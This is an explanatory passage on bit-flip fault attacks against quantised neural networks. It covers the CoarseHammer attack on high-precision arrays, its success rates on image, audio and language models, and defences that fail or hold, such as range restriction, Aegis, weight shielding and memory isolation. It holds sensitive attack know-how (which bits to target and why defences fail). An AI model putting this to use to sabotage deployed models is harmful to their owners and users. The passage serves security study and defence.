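In floating point, the effect of a fault depends more on which bit flips, as *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) explains. A 32-bit number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 bits for its digits. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.75 gives about $2.6 \times 10^{38}$, while flipping the lowest digit bit changes it by about 0.00000006.

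Abumandour and colleagues flipped single random bits to compare faults in the high-precision arrays with faults in the 8-bit weights. In ResNet-18, a flip in a high-precision array lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points and noticeably changed 54% of the numbers passing between layers. A flip in the 8-bit weights typically changed 1% of those numbers and did not lower accuracy. The 8-bit weights hold 90 to 99.8% of the bits in the image and audio networks and more than 99.96% in the language models. Quantised networks had seemed robust because random flips almost always hit these weights.

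### CoarseHammer

The CoarseHammer attack can use a bit flip anywhere in the high-precision arrays. The attacker needs no weights, gradients or data, but must know the architecture, which determines the size of each array and how many bits its entries have.

The tests covered five image networks, one network that recognises spoken commands, and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. A run counted as successful when accuracy fell to the level of always guessing the most common answer. Under ideal placement, where every chosen bit flips, CoarseHammer succeeded within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs on the image and audio networks, and within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of runs on the language models. The highest success rate on any network was 100%, and across all ten the median successful run needed at most 24 flips. On the language models, flipping up to 64 bits chosen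 at random from the whole model succeeded in at most 12.5% of runs.

Since the attack does not use the values of the weights, changing them offers limited protection. In a test on the six smaller networks, the owners continued training for 50 rounds while the attacker flipped up to four bits per round. Accuracy fell to the level of random guessing in every run for four of the networks. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 regained some accuracy between flips, but their average accuracy still dropped from about 95% to 16% and 25%, respectively.

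CoarseHammer requires very little knowledge of the model, but the attacker can't choose the damaged model's answers, unlike in the attack through a public encoder.

### When few memory cells can flip

Accepting any bit in an array matters most when weak cells are rare. Abumandour and colleagues modelled memory in which one cell in 100 million can flip. One gibibyte of it has 262,144 pages, so the chance that some page has a weak cell at one exact position is about $262{,}144 / 10^8$, or 0.26%. If 1,000 positions per page are acceptable, the chance rises to

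$$1 - (1 - 10^{-8})^{262{,}144{,}000} \approx 93\%$$

For the six image and audio networks, it was at least 94.8%. An attack that needs 28 exact bits would find them all with a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-113}$.

In simulations of this memory, CoarseHammer reduced a network to guessing level in up to 84% of runs, depending on the network. DeepHammer, B3FA and the 2019 gradient search never did, although B3FA had 90% of the weight bits and the other two had every weight. DeepHammer flipped more bits than CoarseHammer, but in 8-bit weights, where each flip does less damage. When the standard was eased to a loss of 10% of the accuracy, DeepHammer did better than CoarseHammer in four of 24 combinations of network and memory, and B3FA did in one.

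CoarseHammer also worked on a real server. For nine models, the median accuracy fell to at most 0.3 points above guessing level. For ResNet-50, it fell from 96.1% to 13.4%, compared with 11.2% for guessing. The server's memory had about 37 weak cells per million, thousands of times as many as the sparsest simulated memory, so the attack's advantage on memory with very few weak cells has been shown only in simulation.

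### Defences that fail and defences that remain

Range restriction clips each layer's output to the values seen in normal use, so that one huge number can't spread. It left CoarseHammer's success rate unchanged on all six image and audio networks. Quantised networks already clip their outputs, and in 91% of the layers the defence's limits were the same as the existing ones. Separate, stricter limits for each channel lowered the success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the rate stayed above 96% on the other five networks.

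Aegis, a multi-exit defence, adds small classifiers to inner layers and answers each query from a randomly chosen one. A fault in a late layer therefore affects only some answers. The gradient search had needed up to 38 times as many flips against this defence. For CoarseHammer, the median on ResNet-18 rose from four flips to six, and every run still succeeded. Most of the biases it targets are in early layers, which feed nearly all the exits. Training the exits on CoarseHammer's flips raised the median to ten.

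Protecting selected weights works better against attacks that target those weights. Galil and colleagues used their ranking to shield 1% of the parameters, then allowed the gradient search up to ten flips. The average accuracy loss fell from 89% to zero on ResNet-18 and from 94% to 1.3% on ResNet-50, but only from nearly 100% to 44% on MobileNetV2. Shielding could mean storing several copies of a sign bit and taking a majority vote, or adding an error-correcting code.

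Most such schemes protect only the quantised weights, not the biases. Extending them to the high-precision arrays should add little overhead because these arrays are so small, but Abumandour and colleagues did not test this. An accelerator can also protect the arrays from Rowhammer by keeping them in on-chip memory, although lasers and other kinds of fault can still affect them there.

Other protections try to prevent the flips, whatever the memory contains:

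- The specification for DDR5 memory now includes counters that track how often a program activates each row, but this requires new hardware. Attackers have found ways around the protection in most DDR4 modules, and researchers have produced flips even in memory with error correction.
- The operating system can keep the memory of different programs physically apart. One such system, Citadel, uses 7.2% more memory on average, and another, ZebRAM, up to 50% more. Both would stop any Rowhammer attack from one program on another.

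Preventing the flips also protects against attacks that leave the parameters alone and corrupt the software that runs the model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, flipped a bit in program code instead of the model. Their attack evaded all known defences because these generally guard the model and not the code that runs it.
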